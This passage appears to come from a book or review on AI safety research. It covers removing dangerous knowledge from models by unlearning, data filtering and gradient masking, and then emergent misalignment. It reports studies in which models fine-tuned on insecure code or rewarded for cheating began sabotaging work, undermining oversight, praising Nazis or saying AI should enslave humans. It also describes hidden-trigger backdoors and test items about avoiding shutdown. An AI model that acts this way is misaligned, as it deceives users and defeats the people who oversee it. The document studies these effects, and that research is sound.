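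The quality of the copy is limited by the quality of the original. In the arithmetic test, the model kept 62% accuracy after RMU on the problems it was meant to still solve, compared with 80% after MaxEnt. The copy of the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning than the copy of the MaxEnt model.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the weights to

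θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α = 0.6, the old weights shrink to 40% of their size before the noise goes in. The damaged network then learns to copy the unlearned one. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

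Removal did more damage to the model's other abilities on a realistic task. When the researchers removed knowledge related to dangerous biology and cyberattacks from Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%. They suspect they used too little text to repair it, equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

### Leaving the text out

Developers can avoid leaving hidden traces of a capability in a model by keeping the subject out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter works in two stages. Software first checks every document against a list of technical terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. A small language model then reads the rest and discards those it judges to be about the dangerous subject. Most documents never reach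 the second stage, so filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data. They tested the models on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on the standard version of this test, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess from the options alone, and also scored each answer without showing the others. When answers were scored this way, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss of ability outside biology.

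Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still little computing for a determined adversary. They think good training text would be harder to get, since the public research dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, object that slow relearning does not prove the knowledge is absent, because how fast a model relearns depends on more than the knowledge it contains.

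A filter can also remove parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a harmful capability, while keeping biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced those tokens with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens harmed biology less than discarding whole documents.

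Token filtering and document filtering both became more effective as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered model. The largest token-filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

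This seems to conflict with the translation experiments, in which removing translated sentences hurt the larger model much less. The abilities differ in how well other text can replace what was removed. A model can learn a good deal about translation from text in each language separately, and a larger model may do this better, but ordinary prose doesn't reveal the right dose of a drug. The experiments also use different measures, and a comparison in terms of compute can show a growing gap even if the filtered model is improving.

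### Giving a subject its own weights

Filtering depends on labels, which are often wrong. By one account, the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* flags 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the unwanted text and controlling which weights it changes. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which determines how every weight changes. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by numbers chosen for that example, usually 1 or 0, so that the example changes only one region of the network. The developer can delete that region after training.

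Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project involving Anthropic. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for that subject.

When the model was trained on an article labelled as biology, the whole network processed it, but only the reserved weights changed. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles changed all the weights as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

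The table compares the result with those from a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Each figure is the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still predict the text as well as the tested model, so a high figure means a large loss of ability.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
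|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters' figures for general knowledge are negative because the filtered models spent the saved training on other subjects. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also removed much more neighboring knowledge than the weak filter did. The original form of gradient routing was far less efficient. At the end of training, its model was only about where the weakly filtered model had been a fifth of the way through.

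The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject to the level of an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million.

Masking can work even when some labels are missing, because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights have become useful for a subject, unlabelled text about that subject tends to change them too. One test, on a bilingual model with 64 million weights, left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this test was still tiny.

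A successor, GRAM, gives each subject its own small module next to the main neurons of every layer. Its developers choose the subjects, whereas EMO's experts specialized by topic without labels. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on a subject always changed that subject's module but changed the shared weights only half the time. Switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, including under brief retraining, and did little harm to performance on general text. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, a single training run provides 16 combinations.

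When half the training text had no labels, an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute did as well on a removed subject as GRAM, and one trained with 85% did as well as a filtered model. GRAM was clearly better at removing the subject, but the model still knew a good deal about it. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on removed subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which are found in any text, while large ones learn more that is specific to a subject.

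These experiments show that training can produce something close to a module, but not that ordinary training does so. Roland and colleagues warn that cleanly separating a wanted ability from an unwanted one may be impossible when the two overlap substantially.

The studies also don't establish how long a removal would last. In *DETER* (2026), which removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.03 billion weights, the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers. Training the model against medical text during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining data. By contrast, the weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed 85 million tokens, and the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 300 million. The studies used different subjects and text, and *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions while the other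 two measured loss. A model might quickly reduce its loss by learning to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning much medicine.

### What a model can rebuild

A model that can reason may be able to work out missing knowledge. If a developer removes multiplication but leaves addition, a model that knows what the multiplication symbol means can still work out 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens. Filtering training data works best for facts that no one could derive, such as the results of particular experiments, and worst for abilities that follow from general skills. Models may still infer some missing facts, since GPT-3.5 could identify an unnamed city from distances scattered across separate training examples.

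A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien's group wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The models trained on filtered data answered well. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, made models much worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood all of them.

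O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little danger if people could use the same tool themselves. This is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less so when the task requires finding and combining many documents. Current models do this far better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the study.

Filtering also seems to work less well on behavior than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered toxic and other harmful text from the pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't require particular facts, so a model could pick it up from almost any human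 writing. This hypothesis fits the idea of a human-shaped prior.

### Withholding an ability from most users

A company that runs a model on its own servers can offer different users different abilities. It could train one filtered model and, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, let trusted users connect it to a database of the documents that were filtered out. A filtered model can still use the removed information when it is supplied this way, which is a weakness of filtering in general but useful here. With GRAM, the company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

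A developer could also offer a masked model in two versions, one with the reserved weights and one without. But the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the researchers deleted those weights, as if it had lost 85% of its training compute. For a looser version, the equivalent loss was 30% before deletion and 88% after, compared with 99% after deletion for the strict version. The developer therefore has to choose between better biology performance for trusted users and more thorough removal of that capability for the public.

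A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it has to remove the unwanted capability before release and assume that some users will retrain the model. Unlearning alone is a weak safeguard here. Filtering, masking, or unlearning followed by distillation gives more protection, but no published test covers a model as capable as today's best or an adversary with a large budget.

The tests also provide little evidence about abilities that depend on skill. The researchers trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could do badly on that measure and still find flaws in software, because it learned to program from ordinary code. Reinforcement learning could strengthen that skill, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would persist after post-training.

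Current practice is more modest than the research. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training. A developer that claims to have removed an ability should at least report how much retraining it takes to restore it, and how well the model performs when the relevant documents are in its prompt.

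## Narrow training that changes general behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that a model can pick up a tendency, but not a precise fact, from almost any human writing. Experiments since February 2025 suggest that tendencies are also hard to confine. When researchers trained models to misbehave in one narrow way, the models began to misbehave in many other ways.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

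*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, as they expected.

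The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and coherence. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. In some answers the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

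Their control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. So the insecure code had not simply undone the safety training. The effect also appeared in a base model, which had no safety training to undo, but that result is harder to interpret because the base model answered every question with code. A script that displays "join my cult", for example, is both insecure code and a strange thing to say.

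### What separate modules would predict

Training on flawed code changed a model's answers about ruling the world, which would not have happened if the model had one module for writing code and a separate one for opinions about humanity. The control strengthens this evidence. A second model was trained on the same flawed code, but with prompts that requested it, and its answers did not change. The two training sets differed in what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

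The experiment counts against the idea that a model is made only of independent parts, one per task, but it doesn't show that a model has no separable parts. Parts for grammar and arithmetic, like the selective neurons that Han's group found, could work alongside a shared part that sets the character of the replies, and fine-tuning could change the shared part.

The misalignment also spreads unevenly. Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences generated by a model that had been instructed to be evil, and these sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Similarly, asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the misalignment rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when tested in ordinary prose.

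### Finding the direction of a character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what had changed inside the models. They first reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

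They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, or features, chosen from a set of 2.1 million. It had learned these features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. To find which of these affected behaviour, they steered the original model by adding each feature's direction to its activations. They selected the ten features that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. Subtracting the same directions from the activations of misaligned models made those models less misaligned.

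The strongest feature was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

Across the models examined, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The increase was also an early warning sign, as it was already clear when 5% of the training examples were bad. The usual test found no misaligned answers until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

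Different features affect different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. The mixture of bad behaviour also depended on the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

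Anthropic's method for finding persona vectors, also from 2025, needs only a written description of a trait such as "evil" or "sycophancy", as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers subtract the average activations in replies without the trait from those in replies with it, as Karvonen did for chess skill, and use the resulting vector to steer the model. Developers can also monitor how strongly this vector appears in a model's activations, which may show an unwanted shift in character during training.

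Steering a model too strongly makes it incoherent, which is why Wang and colleagues capped the strength. A direction taken from one model can also have the opposite of the intended effect in another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the open model Olmo on different bad datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each copy. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model more misaligned.

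So there may be no single misalignment direction that works for every dataset, although models trained on similar data have much in common. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Three attention heads were among the five most involved in misalignment in all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with output from the original model cut misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. All three datasets consist of advice, so the study doesn't contradict the finding about insecure code.

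### Learning to cheat

Researchers chose which bad behaviour to train in these experiments, but reinforcement learning can also reward misconduct that nobody wanted. If a model is rewarded when its program passes tests, it may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in this way. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage work and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers openly asked for the cheating during training, the model still learned to cheat, but this no longer affected its other behaviour in the same way.

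Wang and colleagues saw a milder effect in their own models when they trained them on real coding problems that rewarded cheating. The training produced no misaligned answers on their main test, but it increased deception and attempts to undermine oversight. It also made the toxic persona feature more active.

Inoculation prompting changes the request so that the bad behaviour becomes acceptable, much like the control in which users had asked for insecure code. It may not remove the problem completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. The Python results show how that could happen, since a model may pass a test in one format and fail it in another.

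### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character chatbot users mostly interact with. The three Anthropic researchers don't claim that the idea is original. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained on text by many people learns to infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote a passage. In the same year, a pseudonymous writer, janus, described language models as simulators, which can produce many characters without being any of them. Both ideas fit the mathematics of predicting text by many writers.

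Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely to slip an unrequested flaw into someone's code. Three examples of such flaws multiply the odds of malice by 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000, which makes them 125 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change, which matches the result of the control.

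The account also applies to stranger cases. A model trained to use archaic bird names later said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but not on any examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

Studies of the models' internals also support this. Marks and colleagues describe a direction that separates assistant-like characters from others and exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotional content in base models as well as in their post-trained versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas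 in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that affected behaviour, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

I doubt that the odds calculation literally describes fine-tuning. After 6,000 flawed programs it would leave no doubt about the character, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the test questions only a fifth of the time. The examples could also fit a character who is careless, or one who is malicious but usually hides it, but it is easy to think of a suitable character after seeing the result, which weakens the account. Marks and colleagues also attribute some odd behaviour, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to simulate the Assistant. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but if human-like behaviour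 supports the account and other behaviour is put down to faulty simulation, little could count against it. They themselves consider it too strong to treat fine-tuning strictly as an update of probabilities.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had the resulting model write number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. A person reading those numbers would see nothing wrong, so it is hard to say what sort of character would write them. Some of the spread of misalignment must therefore depend on statistical traces that have little to do with character as people understand it.

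### A general change may be easier to learn

Another explanation is that a general change is simpler than a narrow one. Suppose adding a direction v makes a model's advice harmful. To limit the harmful advice to medicine, the model must add v only when the subject is medical. Adding v everywhere is simpler, and training examples that are all medical don't penalise doing so.

There is some evidence that training finds general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. According to the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow task than a narrow one did. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and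 contains far less information than a written example, so the general change must be easy to find.

The argument from simplicity and the persona account explain different things, so they need not be rivals. The argument from simplicity explains why training leads to a general direction rather than a narrow one, but not why a direction that makes medical advice worse also makes a model praise tyrants. The persona account explains that link, because those traits tend to belong to the same characters in human writing.

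Li and colleagues reject explanations based on personas and offer a different way to predict which prompts will draw harmful answers after narrow fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, and both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts.

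Format also mattered. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its harmful answers showed no relationship with distance. They conclude that fine-tuning differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

These results count against the idea that fine-tuning swaps one character for another in every situation, but they are weaker evidence against the persona account in general. An instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, whereas training examples don't specify where the new behaviour applies, so a character could appear mainly in situations that resemble the training. Also, distance from the average training prompt predicts where the harm will appear, but not what fine-tuning teaches. The secure and insecure code datasets had the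 same prompts, and so the same average prompt, but only the insecure code caused misalignment.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

If post-training selects from characters that a model learned in pretraining, developers could change which characters it learns. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights each. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

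Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in the first set of questions but not to those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
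|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples have a large effect, which extends to questions that the documents didn't cover. The effect of bad examples is much less clear. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model had almost no preference, and there was no rise on the second set. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

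All four models then went through the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety examples in its first stage. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

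Developers wouldn't need to retrain a model from scratch to use this method. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. The models with good examples lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

However, the good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Later training on bad data evidently still changed their character, even though it started out better. The test is also simple, since choosing the right option in a short story is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools.

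### A little training can reach many situations

Developers can't write an example for every situation a model will meet, so a shared character is useful if good behaviour in a few thousand conversations makes the Assistant more honest in general. Wang and colleagues found that corrective training can also generalise. They took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although the advice has nothing to do with code. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its general behaviour had recovered further than its coding habit.

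Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Emergent Mirage* that such quick repairs may be partly an illusion. They trained one open model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model, which stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The result shows that a small difference in style can look like a change of character, though it comes from only one model and doesn't show that OpenAI's repair had the same cause.

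Because narrow training can change a model's general behaviour, small errors in the training data can affect its answers on unrelated topics. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records may include bad advice without noticing, and Wang and colleagues saw misaligned answers when only a quarter of the health examples were wrong. Someone could also plant such examples deliberately. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can learn to misbehave when a particular word appears in the prompt and behave normally otherwise, so a buyer who didn't know the word would see nothing unusual.

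Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. According to Marks and colleagues, rewarding the answer "I don't know" would also reward lying, which might make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. Rewarding "I can't say" would keep the secret without rewarding a lie. They haven't published a direct comparison of the two, so this is still a prediction, but it would be easy to test.

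### Does reinforcement learning weaken the human-shaped prior?

Most of these results come from models whose behaviour still comes largely from human text. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human text, as shown by networks that learned chess and Go entirely from self-play. Any goals those networks pursue didn't come from characters in text. If developers keep expanding reinforcement learning, the Assistant might gradually stop resembling any character from pretraining.

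Marks and colleagues expect the argument that post-training only draws out what a model already has to weaken as post-training grows. But they also think the prior may last, because adapting an existing character is an easier way to satisfy most training objectives than building new goal-directed behaviour from scratch. They report that the persona account did not seem to become less useful to them during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is their impression from working with these models every day, rather than a measurement.

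Marks and colleagues describe a sign that post-training changes more than the Assistant's own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. The user would give the model a probability problem if the coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected the prediction of an event the Assistant didn't control. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle whether something other than the Assistant has goals.

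*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made models less sensitive to prompts that assigned them a persona, and could make them worse at playing a character when a user wanted one. Mixing different personas into the training reduced this problem. On PersonaGym, a test of how faithfully a model keeps to a character, models trained this way scored 11.4% higher than models trained the ordinary way.

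This shows that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of characters a model readily plays, but not that the remaining character is less human. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini as a reasoning model. When researchers there then rewarded it for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". Characters from human text were evidently still available to that model, though o3-mini dates from early 2025 and later models have had much more of this training.
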